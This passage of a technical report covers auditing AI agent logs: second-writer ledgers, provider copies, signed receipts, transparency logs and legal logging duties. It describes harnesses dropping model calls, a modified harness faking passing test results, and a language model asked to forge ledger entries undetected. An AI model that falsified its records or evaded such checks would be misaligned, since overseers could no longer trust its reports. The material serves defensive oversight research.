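| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New records from five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| Three harnesses, all rules fixed before the runs | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
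| Two more harnesses, same rules | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the first of these tests, most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the harness records the last tool output of a run but never sends it to the model, so the output has no counterpart on the model side. The researchers had decided in advance to exempt this output for one format, and they extended the exemption to two others after reading the records. The lower figure of one false alarm therefore partly reflects rules fitted to the same data.

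Suppose 10 of 1,000 records contain a falsehood. The checks would find nine or ten of them. If the checks also flagged 37 of every 115 honest records, they would raise about 318 false alarms, and only 3% of the flagged records would contain a falsehood.

The later tests are better evidence on this point because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions to their repository before the first run. The reverse check then flagged none of 140 unaltered records across five harnesses. If these runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate would be below about 2% with 95% confidence, or roughly 20 false alarms in the same 1,000 records. But all the runs used the same 14 tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that bound implies.

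A check that passed every record would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from runs of different tasks. The reverse check flagged all 199.

The omission count for the last two harnesses depends on a correction. The scoring script, finalized beforehand, could not properly read the exported database of one of them, opencode, and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. A corrected reading found all 8.

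The query did less well on omissions that nobody had planted. In the runs with GPT-5.5, its findings covered 28 of the 37 calls that SWE-agent had dropped (76%) and 15 of the 19 affected runs. It found 97% of the planted omissions in the same set of runs. The planted omissions may therefore be easier to find than those harnesses produce themselves.

### An adversary that knows the rules

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the matching rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being caught. The reverse check caught all 65 entries for which the model wrote new text. It missed the other 35, which reused genuine text, because it tested only whether the ledger contained a matching unit.

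In a payment log, this flaw would let a harness list the same genuine payment twice. The researchers tried a stricter check that lets each ledger unit match only once, except for tool outputs that a harness legitimately stores twice. After they repaired that exception, the stricter check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, including 19 that reused genuine text. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from cline, one of the harnesses, while the original check had flagged none of them.

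### Why the model's traffic is not enough

A harness can defeat a comparison with the model's traffic by sending the model the same false output that it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by modifying another harness, mini-SWE-agent. Whenever a task's test failed, the modified harness replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The next request to the model contained the false result, so the model side of the ledger held it too. Because the two records agreed, the checks detected no discrepancy.

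The environment side had recorded the exit code of the test process, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. A separate check compared these codes with the results in the log. It detected the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed and the harness had rewritten the result, and it flagged none of 14 control runs.

The ledger could also mislead a reader who didn't make this comparison. Two of the modified runs ended with the fault unfixed. Claude Sonnet 5 classified both correctly from the harness's log alone, but when it was also given the ledger, it classified both as fixed by the agent. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a firm should use a script to compare the records before giving them to a reader.

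Records from the environment, by contrast, can miss calls that the harness refuses. When the harness refused the 01:15 e-mail, it started no e-mail program, so the call could appear only in the model's traffic. The table lists what each source can show.

| What goes wrong | Model traffic | Processes and files | Provider's copy of the traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harness leaves a model's message out of its log | Reveals it | Does not | Reveals it |
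| The harness reports a failed test as passed to both the model and the log | Does not | Reveals it | Does not |
| The harness changes the last tool output, which the model never receives | Does not | Only if the exit code contradicts it | Does not |
| The operator rewrites the ledger's model traffic | Does not | Does not | Reveals it |

### The provider's copy

The last row concerns an operator who controls both records. If the wholesale firm runs both the harness and the proxy, it could delete the 01:15 call from the proxy's record and then timestamp the shortened version. Comparing the two records would still help the firm find faults in its own harness, but it would prove little to a customer who suspects the firm.

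The model's provider can supply a record that the operator doesn't control. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Every copy matched the ledger's byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same results with either version. An auditor could therefore run the comparison without relying on the operator's copy of the traffic.

This comparison works only while the provider still has the data. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies within 24 hours. In later runs, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls made with the cline harness and 234 of 316 made with opencode. Every returned copy matched the agent's log, but the remaining calls could not be checked this way.

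The researchers also looked up each copy by the call's identifier. If an auditor takes those identifiers from the operator, the operator can hide a call by leaving out its identifier. To test for missing calls, the auditor would need the provider's list of every call from the account during the period. Even a full list would not protect the ledger's record of processes and files, because the provider never receives that information.

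### What the ledger leaves out

The query does not compare the ledger's rows on processes and files with the harness's record, because the record has no corresponding entries. The figure of 109 out of 115 does not cover the side effects of running a tool either, because that test altered only model text, tool arguments and tool outputs. If `reconcile.py` starts another program, the ledger would show that the program started, but neither check would report its absence from the log. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that an application's own trace may lack this kind of step. To detect such omissions, someone would have to decide which processes require an entry and write another rule.

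Some content in the agent's log also has no independent record to compare it with. The reverse check does not read the prompts that a harness writes, so an invented user instruction could pass. For the last tool output, the environment side has only an exit code. If the wholesale agent's final query returned 40 invoices and the harness logged 30, the exit code would not reveal the discrepancy, because it would show only that the query succeeded.

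The test conditions were narrow as well. The runs lasted at most seven minutes and involved programming tasks, which often end in a test with a clear exit code, whereas sending an invoice reminder does not. Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses under one operator and did not test several agents sharing work. Each new record format would need its own rule, and an update to a harness could break an existing rule.

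The amount of storage the ledger uses depends on how the harness saves its record. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. It actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept a copy of each version.

The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback. A full copy of the model's traffic would include the customer correspondence that the wholesale agent read at 01:02. Anyone who can inspect the ledger could read that correspondence, and the firm would have to protect it in a second place. For this reason, Haeberlen and colleagues advised leaving components that handle private text or cryptographic keys out of their auditable logs. The firm could instead store only a hash of each unit, which would still allow exact matching but wouldn't let an auditor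 read a missing unit.

### What an unmatched entry proves

If a genuine ledger contains a unit that the log lacks, the log is incomplete. This does not show that anyone deliberately removed the unit or that the action took place. For example, the harness had refused to run most of the calls missing from SWE-agent's records.

Dai and colleagues classified every finding the two checks reported on 395 unaltered records, including those the exemptions would normally remove. The totals below cover all their sets of runs.

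| Explanation | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Routine differences, such as notes by the harness, shortened outputs and final tool outputs | 270 |
| The harness dropped text or a tool call from the model | 61 |
| The run crashed or reached its time limit before the harness wrote the last unit | 14 |
| The harness labelled its own text as the model's | 1 |
| Other | 26 |

Although 251 of the 395 records had at least one finding, only 33 had a dropped or mislabelled unit that could mislead a reader. Vispute and Kadam interpret unmatched entries in their design as signs of hidden or fabricated actions. Their records differ from those in the table, so the proportions may differ too, but a firm that treated every mismatch as misconduct by its harness would probably be wrong most of the time.

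An entry that appears only in the harness's log is just as ambiguous. The harness may have logged an action that never happened, or the second writer may have been switched off or outside the action's path. As with a missing approval, an auditor can call the entry false only if the second writer's record is complete for that moment and kind of action.

Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between suspecting a node and exposing it. In their system, a node that removes a logged message contradicts a hash it signed, so the other party can prove the removal. An agent's harness normally doesn't sign such a hash for each exchange with the model. A unit missing from its log is therefore grounds only for suspicion, and the operator should have a chance to explain it, perhaps by showing that the run reached its time limit.

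When the two records match completely, the auditor knows only that neither contains a unit the other lacks. Zhao proved that a claim of completeness needs independent coverage of every action in its scope, so a match supports such a claim only for actions that had to pass the second writer. Suppose the wholesale agent uses an employee's laptop, which has a supplier's password saved on it, to change an order on the supplier's website. If neither the harness nor the ledger covers the laptop, their records of the night will both omit the change and still match, and only the supplier will have an entry for it.

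## Receipts from the services acted upon, and proving that none were withheld

The supplier's entry would be more useful to the wholesale firm if the supplier signed it and gave the firm a copy. Such a *receipt* comes from the system that the agent acted upon, so neither the agent nor its harness can write or edit it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol for issuing and collecting receipts, and compares it to Apple's Find My network. A lost tag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location, encrypted so that only the tag's owner can read it.

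Figuera distinguishes the agent's *owner*, for whom it acts, from the *operator*, who runs it. Sello should let the owner learn what the agent did at participating services even if the agent and the operator both give false accounts.

### How a receipt reaches the owner

Suppose the firm's agent pays suppliers through a bank that uses Sello. Each payment involves five steps:

1. The agent sends the request with an *authorization token*, a signed credential that also contains the firm's public encryption key.
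2. The bank checks the token's signature, then makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes down the type of action, the time, hashes of the request and the response, and whether the result was "success", "error" or "denied".
4. The bank encrypts these details with the firm's key and signs the encrypted package with its own secret key.
5. The bank submits the package to a public transparency log, which returns an *inclusion proof* showing that the package is in the log.

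The bank has no directory of agents' owners, so it takes the encryption key from the token. The token issuer's signature prevents a compromised agent from substituting another key, which would leave the firm unable to read its own receipts.

The bank signs the encrypted details together with a readable header, which identifies the bank's key, the log and, only by its hash, the token. To find its receipts, the firm hashes its own copy of the token and queries each log for entries with that hash. For each entry, it verifies the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, then decrypts the details.

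The cryptography takes little computing time. On a laptop with a simulated log, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one. A receipt takes up 467 bytes whatever the size of the request, because it contains hashes of the request and response instead of their contents. The hashes also limit what the firm can learn from a receipt. If the harness's log omits a payment, the receipt shows that the bank made a payment and when, but not the amount or the payee, unless the bank adds them in an optional field.

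Figuera suggests that services should answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so that a slow log doesn't delay the action. A crash between these steps could lose the receipt, unless the service had already stored it durably.

### Ten valid receipts out of twenty

Figuera uses an example to show that a set of valid receipts can be incomplete. The agent makes twenty payments overnight, and the bank submits twenty receipts. In the morning, the firm queries the log for every receipt with its token's hash. The log returns only ten, all of which pass every check.

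A log with four entries is enough to show why. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the entries, of which a and c belong to the firm. The log's root is

root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d)).

To prove that a is in the log, the operator supplies b and H(c || d). The firm combines these with a and gets the correct root. H(c || d) depends on c, but the firm cannot tell from it that c is another of its receipts. The operator can therefore hide c without affecting the proof for a. Likewise, in the case of the twenty payments, all ten proofs would lead to the correct root.

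The inclusion proofs establish that every receipt the log returned is one of the firm's receipts in the log. The firm also needs to know that the log returned every receipt it holds for the firm.

Receipts can go missing even when the operator is honest. Figuera points out that the firm may query the wrong log, or that the search index may lack entries that the log holds. Sello's reference log is Rekor, which the open-source project Sigstore built for software signatures. Rekor's first version didn't index the header field that holds the token's hash. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version has no search index, because the old one was only a "best-effort service". It also no longer accepts entries in COSE, the signature format that Sello uses. Anyone deploying Sello on the new version would have to repackage the receipts and build a separate search service.

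### Showing that the set is complete

Figuera proposes three remedies but hasn't built any of them into Sello.

The first is for the log to sign its answer, stating that the ten receipts are all the matches among its first N entries. This makes a false answer risky but doesn't prevent it. If the bank later gives the firm an eleventh receipt and a proof that it was among those N entries, the firm can show anyone that the signed answer was false. If no other copy turns up, the false answer goes undetected. Figuera sees a draft standard for transparency services as a step in this direction. The June 2026 version, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies how to register a statement and retrieve its receipt, but not how to request every matching entry.

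A *verifiable index* would reduce the need to trust the operator. In Transparency-Dev's *Verifiable Index*, a program reads every entry in a log and applies a published rule to decide which search terms it belongs under. For Sello, the term would be the token's hash. The program then maps each term to a list of positions in the log and computes a single root hash for the whole map. Each lookup returns a list and a proof that it matches that root. An operator who leaves a receipt out of the map gets a different root from anyone who builds it correctly, but the omission is detected only if someone else rebuilds the map and compares the roots. Transparency-Dev's *Outline the problem statement for VIndex* (2025) listed the project as not ready for production, and it still needed disk-backed storage before it could handle large logs.

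Figuera's second remedy is for the firm to download the whole log, compute the root from all the entries, and compare it with the latest root that independent witnesses have signed. A missing entry would change the computed root, so the operator can't hide one. The firm can also try its decryption key on every receipt, which would reveal any receipts under tokens it didn't know about. At Figuera's measured speed, checking a million receipts would take less than five minutes. A busy public log could be far larger, and a billion receipts would fill 467 gigabytes.

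The third remedy is for the bank to submit each receipt to several independent logs and for the firm to query them all. A receipt then stays hidden only if every log withholds it. If each of three logs missed 10% of receipts through unrelated faults, about one receipt in a thousand would be missing from all three, but logs that run the same faulty index software could miss the same receipts.

Using several logs makes payments harder to count. Sello's header names one log, so the bank would need to sign a separate copy of the receipt for each log, and the firm would have to recognise the copies as one payment. Sello treats receipts as the same event if they agree on the service, token, action, hashes and time to the second. That rule would also merge two separate but identical payments made in the same second, unless the bank's responses differed.

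### Numbers, counts and signed periods

The bank could avoid this confusion by numbering the firm's receipts from 1 to 20. It could put each number in Sello's optional encrypted field, so that outsiders can't read it. If the log returns only the even-numbered receipts, the firm can see that the ten odd-numbered ones are missing.

If the log returns receipts 1 to 10, though, the series has no gap, even if later receipts were withheld. The firm also needs the number of the last receipt issued, and must get it from a source other than the log's answer, such as the bank itself.

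The bank must also issue a receipt for every number it assigns, even if the payment fails. If payment number 8 fails and the bank issues no receipt, the gap looks like a withheld receipt. Wang's system closes an action as executed, partly executed, pending or not executed, and the bank could put one of these labels on each receipt.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, apply an expected count to an agent's own record. In their system, an agent attempts a task repeatedly, a separate check judges each attempt, and the harness writes the verdicts to a hash-chained ledger. A verification program reports three findings separately:

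- whether the chain is intact
- whether its latest hash matches the anchor
- whether the ledger accounts for every attempt that the run's receipt claims

The third finding is needed because a ledger with its last rows cut off still has a valid chain. The count helps only if the person who cut the ledger couldn't also change the count, and only if the count and the ledger measure the same thing. For example, when a run reaches its limit of ten attempts, the harness writes an eleventh row to record the halt, so a program that counted rows would report one attempt too many.

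The program returns an error both when a check fails and when it can't perform the check. Automated systems usually treat a program that ends without an error as having succeeded, so a ledger with no hash chain might otherwise pass as intact.

With a *signed period statement*, the firm doesn't have to ask for the count. At the end of every hour, the bank signs a statement such as "between 01:00 and 02:00, this token received numbers 1 to 20". If it issued no numbers that hour, it signs a statement saying so. The bank can publish these statements through the same log. The firm expects one every hour, so it notices if one is withheld. It can't notice a withheld receipt this way, because it doesn't know in advance when the agent will pay someone.

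The table shows which omissions each method would reveal.

| What goes wrong | Consecutive numbers alone | Numbers with the last number or an hourly statement | Reading the whole log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The log withholds receipt 7 | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The log withholds receipts 11 to 20 | Does not | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The log withholds all twenty | Does not | Reveals it | Reveals it |
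| The bank numbers receipt 20 but never submits it | Does not | Reveals it | Does not |
| The bank makes a payment without assigning a number | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| The agent pays through a service that issues no receipts | Does not | Does not | Does not |

To find a payment without a number, the firm needs a count from outside the numbering system, such as the number of debits on its bank statement.

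*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) combines numbering with outside checkpoints in a system that records events on servers for agents that diagnose faults. Each source numbers its events and signs them in hash-chained batches. A collector sends the highest number it has accepted to a separate store. Every search result then has a status of "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap". If a search finds no failures and its status is "complete", the recorder accepted no record of a failure in that period.

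The prototype detected all 500 alterations that He and Yu made to stored data. But it numbers events only when the software hands them to the recorder, so a server could fail without producing a record and the search would still return "complete".

### Certificate Transparency's promise

Web browsers already depend on public logs whose operators promise to publish what they receive. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a *certificate authority*. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's website to a criminal, the bank needs to find out. In a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.

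The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* sets out the rules for certificate logs. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within the *maximum merge delay*, which is conventionally 24 hours. The timestamp reaches the browser with the certificate. Once the delay has passed, anyone who has the timestamp can ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, its signature on the timestamp proves that it broke the promise. Logs may also serve a root as old as the delay, so a fraudulent certificate could be in use for up to 48 hours before anyone can find it.

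The standard also requires an equivalent of the bank's statement for a quiet hour. A log that accepts no entries during a whole delay period must sign its unchanged root again with a new timestamp, so readers can tell a log with no new entries from one that has stopped. Monitors must inspect every new entry in each log they watch rather than rely on searches.

Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs, reports several incidents in which important logs took longer than the promised delay to publish certificates. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes its newer design, which adds a certificate to the log before returning a timestamp that includes the certificate's position. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) limits the delay for logs of the new type to one minute. DeBlasio notes that a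 log could still assign a position first and publish the entry later, so the position alone doesn't prove publication.

Size was another problem with the older design. Let's Encrypt had already cut each section of its logs from a year of data to six months, but Aas reports that a section still held 7 to 10 terabytes and that clients trying to read everything had repeatedly overloaded the database. The newer logs store entries in fixed files that ordinary web servers can deliver, which makes a full download much more practical. An operator of a receipt log could store receipts the same way.

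Using several logs guards against failures as well as dishonesty. Google's Chrome browser requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. The logs must have at least two different operators between them. In July 2025, Chrome retired a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert after "unrecoverable errors" (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that Chrome's engineers run to check whether logs are available, include certificates and remain consistent.

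To resolve the case of the ten missing receipts, the bank could keep the log's signed promise for each of the twenty receipts and send the promises directly to the firm, since a compromised agent might discard them. The firm would then ask the log for an inclusion proof for each receipt. If the log had merely left ten receipts out of its search results, it would have to produce them or break a signed promise.

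Chrome, rather than the promise, is what gets certificates submitted. It rejects public certificates that lack the required timestamps, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a website. Certificates that are never presented to a browser could still go unlogged. DigiCert announced that from June 2026 it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, citing Chrome's policy for certificate authorities.

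A payment network could impose a similar rule by refusing to settle an agent's payment without a logged receipt. Other actions are harder to control this way. If an e-mail has no receipt, nobody can undo its effect once the customer has read it.

### Actions without a usable receipt

No outside service receives a file edit inside the agent's container or the e-mail that the harness refused at 01:15, so none can issue a receipt for either. Sello has a "denied" result, but only a service that received the request can issue it. The model provider's stored copy could help with the refused e-mail, though the provider would confirm only what the model output, not what the harness did with it.

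For services that could issue receipts, the main obstacle is adoption. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and acknowledges that services currently have no reason to take part. Figuera suggests that a legal requirement, a link to payment settlement, or customers who prefer services that issue receipts could give them one. Until then, the firm has to rely on records that its bank and suppliers already keep for their own purposes.

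A participating service also has to recognise the agent. In the earlier example, the agent changes an order on the supplier's website using a password saved on an employee's laptop. The supplier receives no token, so it has no key to encrypt a receipt with and no reason to think an agent made the change. The firm would find no receipt even if the supplier supported Sello.

Figuera suggests partly remedying suppressed receipts by having chosen services issue regular heartbeat receipts whether or not the agent calls them. Like a recorder's heartbeat, these would continue normally while the agent acted by another route, such as a service that doesn't participate, so they wouldn't reveal that action.

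Receipts also depend on the honesty of the service that signs them. A bank that colludes with the operator could issue a receipt for a payment that it never made, or mark a completed payment as denied. Numbering wouldn't expose this, because the bank controls the numbers. Figuera defends against this by comparing records from several services. For example, a real payment should also appear in the records of the supplier's bank, but this helps only if that bank isn't colluding too.

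Sello gives less protection to a customer who suspects the firm itself. The firm holds the tokens and the decryption key, so it could disclose three tokens and withhold a fourth. Figuera proposes also encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key, which would let the regulator read it without the firm's help, but Sello doesn't yet do this.

### What the log reveals to outsiders

Encryption hides the details of a payment but not the header. Anyone reading the public log could see that the bank signed twenty receipts for the same token overnight, or that the agent's activity rises at the end of each month. If they learned whose token it was, perhaps because it leaked from the harness, they could find every receipt issued under it. Certificate Transparency has a similar drawback, since its logs can reveal the names of websites that would otherwise be hard to discover.

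The firm could give the agent a new token for each task, which would make the receipts harder to link. The firm would then have to keep every token, because it needs each one to compute the hash used to search for that token's receipts.

Searching the log also reveals information, because a firm that asks for a token's hash shows the log's operator which receipts interest it. Cryptographers have methods for querying a database without revealing the query, and Figuera considers them for Sello but expects them to add significant overhead. Downloading the whole log avoids the problem, because every reader makes the same request.

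## What law, standards and courts ask of an incomplete record

A legal requirement would give services more reason to issue receipts and operators more reason to keep fuller logs. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but its logging rules apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Some are high-risk because of their uses, listed in Annex III, which can include recruitment, education, migration control and access to essential services. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

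An agent that reminds business customers about unpaid invoices probably falls into neither group, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't cover the overnight run. They would cover an agent that the wholesale firm used to screen job applicants.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives in full, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

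- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified
- helping the provider (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after release
- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation

Articles 19(1) and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. If only the model's supplier has a copy of an agent's refused call, and the firm can't obtain it, the firm's duty to keep logs doesn't cover that copy.

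The three purposes roughly define what must be recorded. If the recruitment agent tries to open an applicant's medical file and the harness refuses, the attempt seems relevant to identifying a risk to the applicant's rights, so a regulator could argue that a system unable to record it fails Article 12. But the article doesn't mention refusals, retries or handovers, and it is open to argument whether a particular retry is "relevant". aai-institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't give specific guidance on what data to record. Zhao writes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

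Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not contain the input data from searches that found no match. An auditor with only these minimum fields couldn't check whether the system had overlooked someone on the list.

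None of the three articles requires a seal, a second writer or a comparison with another record. They also don't specify which component must write the log. A provider could therefore argue that a log written entirely by its own harness complies, even though nobody outside the provider could test whether the log is complete.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended *Article 113* to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. According to the regulation's preamble, delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected.

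The regulation leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. For Annex I products, however, the European Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Those ranges include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a deployer could still have to keep whatever logs a system generates, even if its provider no longer had to meet all of Article 12. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

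The regulation also moves machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements, including those on logs, into the machinery rules. Those rules would then set the logging duties for the maker of a warehouse robot.

Systems already on the market before these dates generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the July regulation clarifies which systems benefit from this grace period. Whether an existing agent comes under the duties may depend on whether replacing its language model counts as a significant change. In the SWE-agent experiments described earlier, using a different model changed how many calls the log omitted, although the logging code stayed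 the same.

### Draft standards for agent logs

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard written for the Act, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the formal draft stage in 2025. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still described the preparation of standards as delayed.

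Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, are also drafting rules for agents. Anyone can submit an *Internet-Draft*, which lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Zhao points out that a "MUST" in such a draft applies to software that implements the draft but creates no legal duty.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can prove their identity and obtain permissions using existing standards. It has progressed further than most drafts. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version, known as AIMS. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log format specifically for agents, but it began in March as an individual submission without a working group behind it. The table compares the July text of the first draft with the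 August revision of the second.

| Question | Kasselman and colleagues, July | Sharif, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which events need entries? | Authorization decisions and later corrective steps, such as withdrawing access | Tool calls, results, decisions, handovers, errors and other defined events |
| When must the entry exist? | Not specified | Before the action, for refusals and for many actions by high-risk systems |
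| Who writes it? | Not specified | The agent may at low trust levels; an independent component should at higher ones |
| Does it show an e-mail's recipient? | Not required | Only as part of a hash of the tool's arguments |
| How is it sealed? | Any tamper-evident method | A hash chain, with optional signatures |
| How long must it last? | As the operator's security policy provides | Twelve months recommended for high-risk systems, six for others |

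The July text published by the IETF (2026) requires enough monitoring to "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution", but its seven minimum fields may not be enough for that. For the e-mail sent at 01:16, they would record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the e-mail tool, the request and decision, the time, and any risk assessment or withdrawal of access. They would not record the customer or the attachment. Zhao found the same omission in the September working-group version and notes that guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation, calls for operators to log tool-call arguments such as these.

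Each entry must also carry an identifier that links it to related records elsewhere, which partly makes up for this. If the mail gateway stores the same identifier, an auditor can get the recipient from the gateway's log. This wouldn't work for the 01:15 refusal, because the e-mail never reached the gateway. If the firm treats the spreadsheet rule as an authorization decision, the entry would show that the harness refused an e-mail, but the attachment could still be unknown.

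The first version of Sharif's draft, from March, allowed an operator to write every entry after the action. In the August revision, Sharif acknowledges that such a log could follow the format without showing that a policy check had ever prevented anything. The revision therefore adds a field that records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. It requires a prior entry for recorded refusals, decisions to refer a matter to a person, and any action by a high-risk system that changes something outside itself, moves money or delegates work. A second entry then reports the outcome and should refer back to the first.

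However, the software fills in this timing field itself, and the hash chain verifies even if the field is false. The draft offers outside timestamps as an option. If a timestamping service signed the entry at 01:15:58 and the gateway delivered the e-mail at 01:16:04, the entry came first, assuming both clocks were right. Without two such times to compare, the reader has to trust the timing field.

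The revision has two further provisions on missing entries. If a crash prevents the software from producing an entry, the software must add a recovery entry when it resumes. The entry that closes a session should also state how many entries the session contains. Neither provision would reveal a call that the recorder never received. Sharif maintains that an agent can't suppress its own audit trail when an independent component writes it, but this is true only of actions that have to pass through that component.

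The August revision is also an unreliable guide to the AI Act. It describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards, but the official text of that provision contains no such requirement. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also gives August 2026 as the starting date, although the EU had postponed the duties a month earlier. A firm that used the draft as a compliance checklist could get its duties and deadlines wrong.

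According to *No Decision Without a Record*, the November revision adds signed completeness statements. Their value, like that of the bank's hourly statements about receipts, depends on who signs them and where the expected count comes from.

*No Decision Without a Record* quotes an October 2026 draft by K. Zhang, *What an Agent Audit Record Can and Cannot Establish*, for the view that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. This agrees with Zhao's proof about logs that an operator writes about itself. Evidence that nothing bypassed the recorder has to come from elsewhere, such as the network rules.

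Other drafts address narrower gaps. One on decision records, submitted to the IETF (2026) in August, points out that a log triggered by actions can't show a permission that nobody used. If the wholesale agent had permission to pay any supplier but made no payments that night, the record would show that permission only if it had a separate entry for it. The drafts also conflict on what should happen when recording fails. *No Decision Without a Record* describes one that requires software to durably record the use of an approval before releasing permission, and another that says hooks that only observe an agent should let it continue.

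The IETF has held a preliminary session, called AUDIT, on whether to form a working group on agent traceability. The session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the practices to develop. A proposed architecture on the IETF site would link a user's intent, the delegation, the permission and the action. According to the proposal, existing systems often capture these as isolated events. As of late November, AUDIT was not yet a working group, so operators can't rely on it for a settled format.

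NIST's 2026 drafts leave part of the same gap. Zhao reports that NIST's draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. An auditor couldn't tell from a model's documentation whether the harness around the model logs refusals. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on identity and authorization for AI agents, with auditing among its topics. The proposal invites comment but imposes no requirements.

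### What a missing entry proves in a US court

Before any of these drafts becomes a standard, courts may have to decide what a gap in an agent's log means. Suppose the customer sues the wholesale firm in a US federal court, claiming that the PDF exposed bank account numbers. The firm replies that its agent never tried to break the rule against sending them, and offers as evidence the log, which records no refused e-mail.

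An opponent might first object that the log is *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it states is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. By the same reasoning, entries that a harness writes automatically may not be hearsay either. The firm would still need to show that the log is what the firm claims it is, for example with evidence under Rule 901 that the logging process produces accurate results.

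If an employee typed an approval into the log, that entry does contain a person's statement. Rule 803(6) can admit it as a business record, but someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its information, at or near the time. The business must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness or a written certification must establish these facts. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was made indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

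Under Rule 803(7), a party may use the absence of an entry to prove that something didn't happen if the business regularly kept a record of matters of that kind and the opponent doesn't show that the circumstances make the absence untrustworthy. The committee that wrote the rule thought a missing entry was probably not hearsay, but included the provision because some courts had treated it as hearsay.

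The wholesale firm fails the first condition. Its harness, like SWE-agent, leaves refusals out of its record, so the firm didn't regularly record them and can't use Rule 803(7) to argue that the missing entry proves there was no refusal. The firm would have a stronger argument that the agent sent no second e-mail through the mail gateway, because the gateway regularly logs every delivery. Even then, the customer could point to an outage that night, and the court or jury would decide how much weight to give the missing entry.

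Rule 902(14) lets a party authenticate data copied from a device with a certified method of digital identification, in practice usually a hash. A matching hash shows that the court has a faithful copy of the log. The court would need evidence other than the seal to establish what the harness was designed to record and whether it was working.

If the customer, rather than the firm, introduces the log, the firm couldn't use the hearsay rule to keep out an employee's damaging note. A party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them against it. The customer might also offer the whole log to show how little it recorded.

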